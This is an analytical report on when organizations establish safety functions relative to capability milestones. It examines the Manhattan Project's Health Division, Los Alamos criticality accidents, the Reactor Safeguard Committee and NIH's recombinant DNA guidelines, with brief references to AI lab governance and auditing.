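# When engineering organizations create safety functions: before or after a new capability is shown

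## What counts as a safety function, and what counts as a capability milestone?

Organizations that build reactors, rockets, aircraft or powerful software usually end up employing people whose job is to keep the product from hurting anyone, but they differ greatly in when they do it. The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the American atomic bomb project, set up a Health Division in the summer of 1942, months before its reactor first ran that December, according to the project's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Uber's self-driving-car unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division until after one of its test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in March 2018, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

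Creating a safety function early may also have disadvantages. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) repeats a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects, but nobody understands them until it is in wide use. Safety staff who arrive early can still change the design, but they have to guess what will go wrong. Staff who arrive after an accident know at least one thing that went wrong, but by then the design, budget and schedule are all harder to change. Comparing organizations on this point requires defining "safety staff" and "early", which is harder than it looks.

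### Who counts

A *safety function* is a named role, team or office whose main duty is to prevent harm from what the organization builds or operates. People in spaceflight already use the term this way. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, repeats a 2002 task force's complaint that NASA, the US space agency, lacked "a truly independent safety function with the authority to halt" a critical part of a mission. Nuclear engineers also use the term for equipment. In *10 CFR 50 App A*, a set of US design criteria for nuclear plants, the safety function of a plant's on-site power system, such as a diesel generator, is to keep the core cooled and the containment intact even if the off-site supply has failed. The question of timing concerns roles, teams and offices, not equipment.

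The most important part of the definition is that safety must be the "main duty". Every competent engineer does some safety work, such as adding a relief valve or refusing to sign off a cracked weld. But their main responsibility is a working design, so they don't count as a safety function. A manager who handles safety as a second job, as Uber's head of operations did, doesn't count either.

This test is strict, and it can be unfair to careful organizations. Early NASA was reputed to have the best system-safety engineering in the world, but it had a central reliability office only briefly. The office was gone from the organization charts by 1963, and for some years afterwards contractors and project offices ran what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board calls a "loose federation" of risk assessment. The date of a safety function is therefore a poor proxy for when people began to take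 care. It is still a practical measure, because outsiders can look up when an office was founded and what powers it has, but they can't do the same for diligence spread across a thousand engineers.

Bodies outside the organization also fall outside the definition. A regulator works for the government, and an advisory board makes recommendations. After a fire killed three astronauts in a ground test in January 1967, Congress set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, nine senior people, at most four of them NASA employees, to review safety studies and operations plans. It also ordered NASA to open safety offices at headquarters and at its human spaceflight centers. Of these, only the offices count as safety functions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies give outside auditors deep access to private information to check the companies'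 safety claims. Like other outside auditors, they wouldn't count as a safety function, because they don't run a company's safety program.

Some groups are hard to classify as internal or external. Barkett and colleagues recount that during the certification of the 737 MAX airliner, Boeing employees acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration did much of the safety analysis that the regulator nominally oversaw. Because Boeing employed them, this report counts such a group as part of the company when dating and comparing safety functions.

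### Milestones and the lead

A *capability milestone* is a dated event showing that a technology works. Three are worth keeping apart.

The first demonstration occurs when the machine does what its builders hoped, even once. The people at risk are mostly the builders. First use outside the laboratory exposes people who had no part in building the machine. A drive on a public road counts as outside use even if the company calls it a test. Large-scale use matters because it makes rare faults likely to appear. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 trips has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 100 trips, but it will appear about a hundred times in a million trips. Safety staff who start work after a small trial but before wide use may therefore still start before the failures that matter most occur.

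Large-scale use has no natural start date, so analysts have to pick a threshold, such as the thousandth aircraft or the millionth user. They should pick it before looking at when the safety office opened. "Outside the laboratory" is also hard to apply to software. Brundage and colleagues point out that an AI model can cause harm even if the company never deploys it in an external-facing system. If a company's own staff rely on a model for months before release, the release date falls after the risk began.

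The *lead* is the time by which a safety function precedes a stated milestone:

lead = date of the milestone − date the safety function began

A negative lead means that the safety function came after the milestone. Whether a function came before or after a capability can depend on which milestone is used. Suppose a laboratory demonstrates a new machine in March 1950, opens a safety office in January 1952 and begins running the machine in public in June 1953. The office's lead is minus 22 months relative to the demonstration and plus 17 months relative to public operation. A critic can truthfully write that the laboratory ran a dangerous machine for almost two years without safety staff, and the laboratory's press office can truthfully reply that the staff were in place well over a year before the machine ran in public.

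The two leads differ by 39 months, the time between the demonstration and the public opening, regardless of when the safety office was created. This makes leads over public use hard to compare across organizations. The builders of a technology that takes decades to leave the laboratory will have a long lead even if they were slow to hire safety staff. If a product goes from prototype to public in a year, its builders can't have a long lead unless they hired safety staff before they had a prototype. Comparing one organization's lead over a demonstration with another's lead over public use is even more misleading, and it is easy to do by accident.

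The starting date also needs care, because organizations announce offices before they staff them. When a source gives only a season, the lead is uncertain by up to three months, which hardly matters for a lead of five years but exceeds a lead of six weeks. Offices also close, so a function that began two years before a milestone and lapsed after one year would count as having a positive lead, even though nobody was working in it when the milestone was reached.

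The lead also doesn't show the reason for the timing. The invented laboratory might have opened its office in January 1952 because a worried physicist insisted, because an insurer refused cover, or because a rival's machine had killed a technician. The *trigger* is the event or pressure that led an organization to create the function when it did, and two organizations with the same lead can have quite different triggers.

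### Authority

Safety staff rarely run the work they worry about. They sit to one side of the managers who do, so a good deal depends on what those managers must do when the safety staff object. There are roughly four levels, which the invented laboratory can illustrate on the eve of its first public run:

- *Advise.* The safety office writes to the director that the brakes need another test. The director may act on the note or throw it away.
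- *Require consultation.* The director can't fix a date until the office has given a written opinion, but may then go ahead against it.
- *Delay.* The office can hold up the run, either for a set time or until someone more senior overrules it.
- *Forbid.* Without the office's signature there is no run, and nobody who answers for the schedule can sign in its place.

The 2002 task force on the shuttle suggested that an independent safety group hold one of "three keys" to the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, with NASA and the operating contractor holding the other two. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the scheme imperfect but agreed on the principle that an independent function should be able to shut down launch preparations.

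A safety function can have formal authority that it is unable to use in practice. NASA officials told the same board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble, and the board concluded that this was not true in reality. Although NASA's headquarters safety office signed the readiness certificate, which looks like a power to forbid, the shuttle's safety staff depended on the program for resources and could do little detailed analysis of their own. They could either rubber-stamp the engineers' conclusions or try to win an argument in committee against people who almost always had more information.

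It also matters who bears the burden of proof. In Barkett and colleagues' account of the shuttle Challenger, lost in January 1986, managers had once needed to show that a flight was safe. Schedule pressure reversed this, so that engineers who wanted to wait had to show that the flight was unsafe. Engineers can keep the formal right to object after such a change, but that right may be worth much less. For AI systems, Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing in stages, making each new stage conditional on positive evidence of safety, and keeping the authority to halt separate from the authority to ship.

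### Independence

*Independence* is how separate the function is from the people responsible for schedule and output. Its three parts are the reporting line, the budget and careers.

The reporting line is the easiest to find out because it is on the organization chart. US nuclear rules require quality-assurance staff to report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule, according to a presentation by the federal nuclear regulator (NRC, 2009). In the shuttle program, by contrast, one division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the center, the program and headquarters on safety matters at the same time, so he had to provide an independent assessment of his own activities.

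Funding is a less visible source of pressure. NASA's programs "bought" safety services from the safety organizations at its centers, and how much each program could buy depended on its funding. The safety engineers' customer was therefore the project they were reviewing. Similarly, a safety engineer who wants to hold up a launch is under pressure if her next promotion depends on the manager trying to make the launch date, even if no one threatens her. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also noted that careers in safety at NASA had lost prestige, which gradually affects who applies for the jobs.

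An office can be independent in one of these ways and dependent in the others. For example, it may report directly to the director while the project building the machine pays its staff and takes them back after two years. Independence is also separate from authority. An independent safety office has little authority if it can only write memos, while a chief engineer who has a veto but must also meet a deadline has authority but little independence.

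A safety organization can be too independent. After the Columbia accident, congressional staff asked David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University who had given input to the accident board, how to design a safety organization. *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) answers that it should be independent, involved, informed and informative, and that these requirements conflict. Woods wanted it to have direct funding, outside headquarters' control, and leaders chosen and held accountable outside the normal chain of command. But staff who are too far from daily work end up tabulating irrelevant counts. They also have what Woods calls the problem of "cold water and an empty gun": their questions stop production, and then, when the line engineers ask for help, they have little to offer. This seems right, and it means that a very separate office may be one that managers have sidelined.

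### Which organizations leave a record

The Manhattan Project, the early genetic engineers, NASA, the US Navy's submarine force, Uber, Boeing and the leading AI companies have all left enough written records for an outsider to date their safety functions and see what prompted them. This makes them useful to study, but it is also the main reason not to treat them as a fair sample.

Inquiries after disasters make internal records public. Investigators of the Uber crash published which policies the company had, who held which duties and how often supervisors reviewed video of the drivers. No healthy company publishes such details about itself. A firm whose safety office catches a fatal flaw has no reason to publish the memo, and may never know which of its catches was the important one. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the 737 MAX because these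 cases left the kind of documentation that "intact organizations withhold". They say that the cases establish how the dynamics operate, but not how often they end in failure.

Relying only on accident inquiries can be badly misleading. For example, if 90 companies appoint safety staff late, 10 appoint them early, and one in ten of each group has a fatal accident, the inquiries will describe nine late companies and one early one. Someone who reads only the inquiries will conclude that appointing safety staff late causes fatal accidents, although timing makes no difference in this example. The same inquiries would also be consistent with early appointment greatly reducing the risk. We can't distinguish these possibilities from the inquiries alone, because they leave out the companies that had no fatal accident.

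Hindsight adds to the problem. Investigators who know that a part failed look for the office that should have caught it, and Woods observes that signs of danger which were subtle and scattered beforehand look strong and unambiguous afterwards. Deliberately adding successful cases only partly corrects this. The Columbia board compared NASA with two Navy programs and a launch-verification organization, but it chose them because they had largely avoided accidents, so it still selected organizations by their outcomes. The Manhattan Project has a large archive because it was famous and the bomb worked.

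Evidence about the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is slanted for different reasons. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments of these labs rely on public information and public products. The company has therefore usually decided what outsiders see. Departing employees supply some of the rest, but people who leave over a disagreement are not a random sample of the staff.

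Cases chosen this way show how something happens but not how often. One well-documented case is enough to prove that an organization can hire safety staff before its machine works, or that a safety office whose signature is required can still fail to stop anything. Estimating how often either happens would require a list of every organization that built something comparably dangerous, including those that nobody had reason to investigate.

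## Why did the Manhattan Project have a health division before it had a reactor?

In January 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton chose the University of Chicago as the site for a nuclear reactor, then called a pile. Nobody had yet made one work. The plan was to spread lumps of uranium through a large stack of graphite. Graphite slows the neutrons that a splitting uranium atom gives off, which makes them more likely to split other atoms. If each split led on average to at least one more, the reaction would sustain itself. It would also turn some of the uranium into plutonium, which the project wanted for a bomb.

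The scientists worried about radiation from the start, according to the Department of Energy's *Life at the Met Lab*. At a chemistry conference in April 1942 they discussed waste disposal, contamination of air and ground water, and how to protect workers. In July Compton set up a Health Division and hired Robert Stone, a radiologist from the University of California, to run it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Effects of Radiation* (2014), Compton gave the division the equally important aims of protecting the project's workers and protecting the public from any hazards the work created.

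In mid-November 1942 a group under Enrico Fermi began stacking graphite in a squash court beneath the stands of Stagg Field, the university's disused football ground. The finished pile held about 42 tonnes of uranium and 330 tonnes of graphite, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the physics. The pile first sustained a chain reaction on 2 December.

The Department of Energy dates Compton's founding of the division only to July, so the division preceded this first demonstration by 124 to 154 days, or four to five months. Its lead over other milestones was longer. The first large plutonium-producing reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started up in September 1944, about 26 months after the division was founded, and the first bomb test came three years after the founding.

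The health division was created before the project had a reactor, but after people in Chicago had begun handling radioactive samples. The Manhattan District (1946), the army organization that ran the project, noted in its medical history that many of the materials its doctors had to study were already in use in laboratories, and some in factories.

### What health physicists did

Stone's division employed physicists as well as doctors. One of the physicists, Ernest Wollan, had studied cosmic rays with Compton. His Health Physics Section was the first group to work full time on radiation safety, according to *It Belonged to Wollan* (1996), an article from ORAU, a university consortium based at Oak Ridge. The National Park Service's *Health Physics* explains that the name "health physics" was partly a disguise, since it gave outsiders little idea of what the section did.

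Wollan's first task was to work out how much shielding the pile needed. A given thickness of concrete stops a roughly fixed fraction of the gamma rays that reach it. If one layer lets half of them through, two layers let through a quarter and ten layers about a thousandth. Wollan also needed to know how much radiation the pile would emit, but nobody had ever measured a working one. On the day of the run, he put a radiation detector on the balcony above the pile, with a movie camera to record its readings. He then seems to have spent some of the experiment outside on the pavement with a survey instrument, checking his shielding calculations.

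The section also had to invent ways to measure how much radiation each person received. Existing pocket detectors often gave false readings. Photographic film darkens when radiation hits it, but it overreacts to low-energy rays. In September 1942, Wollan and a colleague, Norm Goldstein, began work on a better method. The eventual badge held a packet of dental film behind a millimeter of cadmium, which evened out the film's response. The section began issuing standard badges in late 1943, a year after the reactor first ran, so it was less ready than its founding date might suggest.

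A measurement of exposure is useful only if there is a limit to compare it with. Radiologists had been setting limits since 1924, when the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a monthly limit of one hundredth of the dose that reddens skin, according to the museum's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine Before the Manhattan Project* (2017). *Classification of radiation effects for dose limitation purposes* notes that international recommendations of 1934 used the term "tolerance dose", which assumed that radiation below some level was harmless. Scientists have since dropped that assumption for effects such as genetic damage.

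There was no exposure limit for plutonium, because almost no plutonium had existed until the project made some. Stone's staff first thought it was much safer than radium. According to *Robert S. Stone*, the museum's biography, Stone had concluded by 1945, after animal studies, that it was 20 times as toxic as they had thought. Early on, the treatment for a worker who had taken in radioactive material was "vacations, transfusions, and hope".

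Day-to-day monitoring combined new physics with older medical methods. Workers wore badges and finger rings containing film, and gave blood, urine and breath samples. Doctors checked their fingerprints for damaged ridges. Blood counts were a poor guide because they vary so much among healthy people, but the doctors found no better biological test.

### Why it came early

Compton later recalled that the push came from the physicists, who knew that few of the early experimenters with radioactive materials had lived long, and who expected to handle materials millions of times more active. They asked, "What was their own life expectancy?" The April conference shows that the concern was real at the time, which matters because people tend to remember themselves as careful.

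The physicists had good reason to worry. Doctors began using X-rays almost as soon as Wilhelm Roentgen discovered them in 1895, and by 1898 Britain's Roentgen Society had a committee on X-ray injuries. In the 1910s and 1920s, women who painted watch dials with radium paint shaped their brushes to a point with their lips and swallowed some of the paint. Many fell ill and some died. Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied them through the 1930s and by 1941 had helped set the first limit for radium in the body, according to a Department of Energy oral history. The Manhattan District wrote that it knew the hazards of radioactivity "in a general manner" from the dial-painting industry.

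The Health Division was therefore created before the project had a reactor but well after radiation had injured people in other industries, which makes it a weaker example of foresight. Collingridge's dilemma hardly applied to radiation exposure in 1942, because those injuries had already shown what the main effects were. The biologists who wrote rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s had no such injuries to learn from.

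The scientists who feared for their health also had two advantages that the dial painters had lacked. They were the people Compton most needed, and he worked in the same laboratory, so he was in danger too.

### Who decided that the reactor could run in a city?

Compton had planned to build the first pile in the Argonne Forest, about 25 miles from Chicago. In October 1942 construction workers there went on strike, and Fermi suggested Stagg Field instead, according to the University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*. Compton agreed without telling General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, or the civilian committee overseeing the uranium work. The committee found out in November, which caused what Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls "a brief scare". Compton also didn't ask the university's president, Robert Hutchins. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest*,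 he argued that Hutchins could only have said no, and that this would have been the wrong answer.

Fermi's group designed the precautions for the run. The main control was a set of rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, the builders kept the rods locked in place while they finished the pile, and on the night of 1 December they postponed the test until Fermi could be there.

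*The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) reconstructs the next day from participants' memories. One set of rods would drop into the pile automatically if the neutron count passed a threshold. Another rod hung from a rope, and a physicist stood by with an axe to cut the rope. Three more men, among them Alvin Graves, waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it if the rods failed. The automatic rods dropped once, late in the morning, because someone had set the threshold too low, and Fermi then sent everyone to lunch.

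Fermi had sound physical reasons for confidence. Most of the neutrons from a splitting atom come out immediately, but a little under one percent come out seconds later. If the reaction depends on these late neutrons to keep going, its power grows slowly enough for someone to control it by hand. Reed (2020) adds in *Piles of piles* that a reactor of this kind can't explode like a bomb, because the reaction is too slow and the pile would melt first.

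Even so, the people who wanted the result also judged the risk, on behalf of a city that knew nothing about it. Johnson (2016) argues in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that government scientists are generally prone to misjudge the danger of their own experiments, and that courts should be able to review such decisions. The safe outcome in Chicago does little to rebut that argument, because an experiment with a one in ten chance of disaster would still end safely nine times out of ten.

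The Health Division calculated the shielding and took readings, but Compton and Fermi decided where and when the pile would run. The pile's designers provided the protection against a runaway reaction. They were very good, but preventing accidents was not their main duty.

### Los Alamos and the Trinity test

The division soon lost influence. It depended on the army for money and permission to do research. By the spring of 1943 Groves had become impatient with its precautions against hazards that still seemed abstract, because the precautions threatened to slow the work. He set up a separate medical section, whose powers superseded Stone's, and chose Stafford Warren to run it. Warren had industrial experience from the Eastman company, and he soon became Groves's personal doctor and one of his few confidants. Warren thought "normal industrial practices were good enough", according to the National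 Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014), and wanted special standards only where there was proof of prompt, clear-cut harm. Radiation-induced cancers would never have met this test, because they can take decades to appear.

At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, the doctor Louis Hempelmann ran the health group under Warren's overall supervision. His main duty was taking blood samples, with a small staff that included Fermi's wife, Laura, according to the museum's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project* (2017). Chicago was supposed to supply radiation detectors, but by 1944 there were so few that Los Alamos started building its own. In March 1945, Hempelmann and others were still asking J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, to give higher priority to detecting plutonium in workers' lungs, according to the Department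 of Energy.

In August 1944 Donald Mastick, a chemist at the laboratory, accidentally swallowed about ten micrograms of plutonium. Hempelmann pumped his stomach. Plutonium was so scarce that Mastick then had to recover it from the stomach contents himself.

Los Alamos carried out the first bomb test, called Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Shortly before, two of its physicists had warned that the explosion could drop radioactive dust on nearby ranches and towns. Hempelmann's colleague James Nolan drew up a safety plan that included evacuation and took it to Groves. Nolan later recalled that Groves, who feared leaks, asked him whether he was some kind of Hearst propagandist, meaning a tabloid journalist. Groves eventually provided monitoring teams and a detachment of soldiers ready to evacuate people. But *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model* explains that nobody warned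 the residents, because the test was secret, chiefly to keep other countries from learning how far the project had got.

The soldiers evacuated no one. Five days after the test, Warren reported to Groves that the dust had potentially been a very serious hazard across a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any future test be held at a site with no inhabitants within at least 150 miles. The health staff had obtained instruments and a contingency plan, but had no say over whether the test went ahead at that site. Groves and Oppenheimer made that decision, and Groves wanted a result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam.

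Doctors had even less to do with the largest risk the project considered, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that it wouldn't. Johnson notes that the question still wasn't public in 1946.

### Two deaths from the same experiment

A bomb designer needs to know how much plutonium will sustain a chain reaction, and how that amount changes when the metal is surrounded by a material that reflects neutrons back into it. Experimenters at Los Alamos measured this by stacking reflector bricks around the plutonium by hand and watching the neutron count rise. An operator has time to react in a slow graphite pile because some of the neutrons that sustain the reaction are released after a delay. But adding one brick too many around a compact lump of metal can let the reaction grow on only the neutrons released immediately by fission, and it then multiplies many times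 over before anyone can react.

In late 1944 or early 1945, the physicist Otto Frisch proposed to produce a burst of fission on purpose by dropping a slug of uranium through a ring of similar material, so that the reaction would last about a thousandth of a second. According to Malenfant in *Criticality Safety*, a safety committee that included Fermi and Richard Feynman heard the proposal. Feynman compared it to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon. Frisch's team ran the experiment, called "Dragon," from behind a wall of concrete blocks. Two bursts were larger than planned, but nobody received more than about 25 rad, too little to cause lasting effects.

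No wall shielded the people who did these experiments by hand. On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere, alone except for a security guard. His neutron counters showed that adding the next brick would make the assembly supercritical. He was pulling it away when it slipped and fell onto the stack, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000). He died 25 days later.

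The laboratory then banned people from doing such experiments alone. When Louis Slotin had his accident on 21 May 1946, seven other people were in or near the room. Alvin Graves, who had stood above the Chicago pile with the cadmium solution, had asked for a demonstration, and Slotin offered to do one "in about two minutes". Raemer Schreiber, a physicist working nearby, joked that he would leave if it took two minutes but stay if it took half an hour. Slotin lowered a hollow beryllium shell over the plutonium, keeping it slightly open with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin flipped the shell off by hand, which ended the reaction, but he died nine days later.

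*Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) includes the memo Schreiber wrote a week after the accident. The health physicists' monitors were running in the room, and afterwards Schreiber laid a handful of film badges on the shell at Slotin's suggestion. But he thought that no monitor-driven safety device he had seen at Los Alamos could have stopped the reaction in time. Film badges can be used to keep a worker from accumulating a harmful dose over a year, but here they could only help estimate the size of the fatal dose.

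Schreiber also insisted that Slotin had not been negligent. The experimenters had nominally followed the existing rules, and the observers who understood the procedure had agreed to it "by their silence". He expected new rules alone to achieve little, and wanted experimenters to send a plan for each new assembly to several people, any one of whom could veto it. He also wanted observers in the room whose job was to stop anything dangerous, and said that anyone who was no longer nervous about the work should change jobs.

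The deputy director suspended all hand assembly until the laboratory had a building for remote control. Schreiber had warned that remote control might make things worse, because a machine without a fast shutdown device could allow a real explosion, which Slotin had prevented by hand. But in April 1952 a calculation error at Los Alamos led to a burst of about 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> fissions, compared with about 10<sup>16</sup> in Daghlian's accident, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971). Nobody was hurt, because the remote building kept the operators at a distance.

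### Did the early start leave a hazard uncovered?

It seems about half right to say that the Health Division protected people from slow exposure to radiation, the hazard Compton created it for, but not from sudden bursts.

It is hard to establish how well the division protected workers. Between January 1943 and June 1945 the Manhattan Project recorded 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries, a rate about 62 percent below private industry's. But these figures cover ordinary accidents and can't include cancers that appeared decades later. The division did less well at protecting the public, its other responsibility. Hanford and Oak Ridge released large amounts of radioactive material into nearby rivers. Some health staff also caused harm directly. Between 1945 and 1947 project doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how fast the body excretes it, and Stone played a significant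 part in overseeing the injections.

The second half is true because Los Alamos had no one whose main duty was to stop a hand experiment. The hazard was already known, since Fermi had planned for a runaway reaction in 1942 and the Dragon's operators had stood behind concrete. Schreiber's proposed vetoes and observers would have filled the gap. If this is right, founding the Health Division a year earlier would probably not have saved Daghlian or Slotin, but giving someone the power in 1945 to forbid hand assembly might well have.

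### The Reactor Safeguard Committee

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the project in January 1947. That autumn it created a Division of Biology and Medicine to coordinate research, with an advisory committee that reported directly to the commission's chairman, according to ACHRE's *The Atomic Energy Commission and Postwar Biomedical Radiation Research*, part of a federal inquiry into human radiation experiments. Also in 1947, the commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee, led by the physicist Edward Teller, to review the hazards of proposed reactors before anyone built them.

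The committee could only advise, and most of its members were outside scientists serving part time, so it was not a safety function. The commission, which was paying for the reactors, made the decisions. Yet the committee had a good deal of influence, mainly over where reactors were built. It objected to an experimental reactor that General Electric wanted to build near Schenectady, New York, and the company moved the project to a more remote site at West Milton. It also opposed putting a powerful test reactor near Chicago, and the commission eventually built it in Idaho. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, covers both of these site choices alongside reactor safeguards.

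In 1950 the committee published a rule of thumb for how far the public should live from a reactor:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

By the formula, one of Hanford's wartime reactors, at 250,000 kilowatts, would need five miles. The Chicago pile, which ran at about half a watt on its first day, would need just over a foot. Nobody meant the formula for such a case, but the short distance makes some sense because a reactor's power largely determines how much radioactive waste builds up inside it. After a few minutes at half a watt, Fermi's pile contained almost none to release. Compton's choice of site was therefore probably less reckless than it sounds, although nobody had the job of checking it.

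### The five facts

- *Milestone:* the first self-sustaining chain reaction, on 2 December 1942.
- *Lead:* plus four to five months for the Health Division. Los Alamos stopped assembling critical masses by hand only after two deaths.
- *Trigger:* physicists' fears for their own health, based on known injuries to X-ray and radium workers.
- *Authority:* advise. Compton, and later Groves, could overrule the division.
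- *Independence:* low. Stone answered to the man building the reactor and relied on the army for funds, though he had a university post to go back to.

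## Why did biologists write safety rules before genetic engineering was an industry?

Unlike the Chicago physicists who feared radiation, the molecular biologists of the early 1970s worried about a technique that had never hurt anyone. In this technique, one enzyme cuts DNA from two different organisms, leaving ends that fit together, and a second enzyme joins the pieces into a single molecule called recombinant DNA. When biologists put this molecule into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the molecule each time it divides.

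A Stanford University group under the biochemist Paul Berg reported the first such molecule in October 1972. It combined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. By June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford's Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA), each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the hybrid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

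### The experiment that Berg gave up

Berg had also planned to put his SV40 hybrid into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. In June 1971, his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object to putting tumor-virus genes into "a bug that grows in your gut" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

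Berg asked other scientists what they thought. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily argued about the hazards over beer until midnight. He also visited virologists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of this research in the United States. Their building was dedicated to scientists who had died of diseases they caught through their research, though none of those deaths involved recombinant DNA. That autumn Berg postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment, and he never went back to it.

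Berg's decision to give up his tumor-virus experiment applied only to his own laboratory. When Boyer described the plasmid work at a conference in June 1973, the biologists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy asked Berg to lead the study. By then other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment. Berg told Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked".

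In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science* with four proposals, which NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reproduces. The group asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they didn't naturally have, and linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They also urged care in putting any animal DNA into bacteria, asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

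NIH established the committee on 7 October 1974. About 150 people attended the meeting, held at the Asilomar conference center in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard at all. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what might happen in court if someone got hurt. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to agree on something. The next day they voted to resume most experiments under safeguards and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. Four or five people voted against, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected to approving a text he hadn't seen.

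The NIH committee held its first meeting the following day and adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules. It then spent most of 1975 writing its own rules. Most of the critics who wrote in about its July draft thought it too lax. NIH issued the final guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH (1976).

### Two years late or eight years early

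The table gives the lead, in months, over four milestones. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded, was the first company set up to exploit the technique. The first commercial product was human insulin made by bacteria.

| Milestone | Lead of the NIH committee (October 1974) | Lead of the guidelines (June 1976) |
|---|---|---|
| First recombinant DNA molecule published, October 1972 | −24 | −44 |
| Joined plasmids in bacteria reported, June 1973 | −16 | −36 |
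| Genentech founded, April 1976 | +18 | −2 |
| Insulin approved for sale in the US, October 1982 | +96 | +76 |

The second column of leads is fairer because the NIH committee consisted of scientists who gave part-time advice, so, like the Reactor Safeguard Committee, it doesn't strictly count as a safety function. The NIH Office of Recombinant DNA Activities and the safety committees that NIH required at universities do count, and they arrived with the guidelines. That was two months after the first genetic engineering company was founded, but more than six years before it had anything to sell.

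That lead was long partly because the science was hard. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that people at Asilomar expected useful products soon, but learning to manipulate genes took longer than they had thought. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist, had helped organize the meeting.

### How containment worked

Nobody had data on how dangerous any particular recombinant was. The committee therefore started from the most dangerous ingredient, required at least the precautions that biologists already used for it, and set the levels high, intending to lower them later. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains the two scales the committee used.

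The first scale graded physical containment from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was an ordinary one with open benches. At P2, scientists used safety cabinets for any work that might produce a lot of spray. A P3 laboratory had controlled access and an inward flow of air to help keep germs inside. A P4 laboratory was sealed, with air locks, showers and treated exhaust air, and scientists worked through glove ports.

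The second scale was biological, and ranked host bacteria by how poorly they would survive if they escaped. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which doesn't usually settle in a healthy gut. For EK2, biologists had to disable the bacterium or the DNA carrier so that the inserted genes had at most a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. EK3 systems also had to pass tests in animals or people.

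Each permitted experiment with *E. coli* got a level on both scales. Random fragments of bird DNA needed P3 and EK2. If a researcher purified one bird gene to 99 percent and showed it to be harmless, either level could drop by one step. Primate DNA seemed riskier because it might contain genes that would act in the human body or viruses that could infect people, so it needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. In January 1977, nobody had an approved EK3 system and few places had a P4 laboratory.

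NIH banned some experiments, such as those using genes for botulinum toxin or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. It also prohibited releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. Researchers needed special permission to grow more than ten liters of culture if the DNA was known to make something harmful.

### What a local committee could refuse

NIH required each institution to have a biohazard committee, later called an institutional biosafety committee. The committee gave advice and checked that the laboratory and its equipment met the required level. Scientists applying for NIH money had to include a certificate that suitable facilities, procedures and training were in place, so a committee could hold up an experiment by declining to certify them.

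But the committee had no formal say on whether the experiment itself was too dangerous. The scientist proposed the hazard level, and the NIH panels that reviewed grant applications checked it. *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* explains that researchers preferred this arrangement because they didn't want colleagues at their own institutions second-guessing their plans. Donald Fredrickson, who wrote both histories and issued the guidelines as NIH director, came to think that the scientists had made it difficult to return responsibility to those institutions later.

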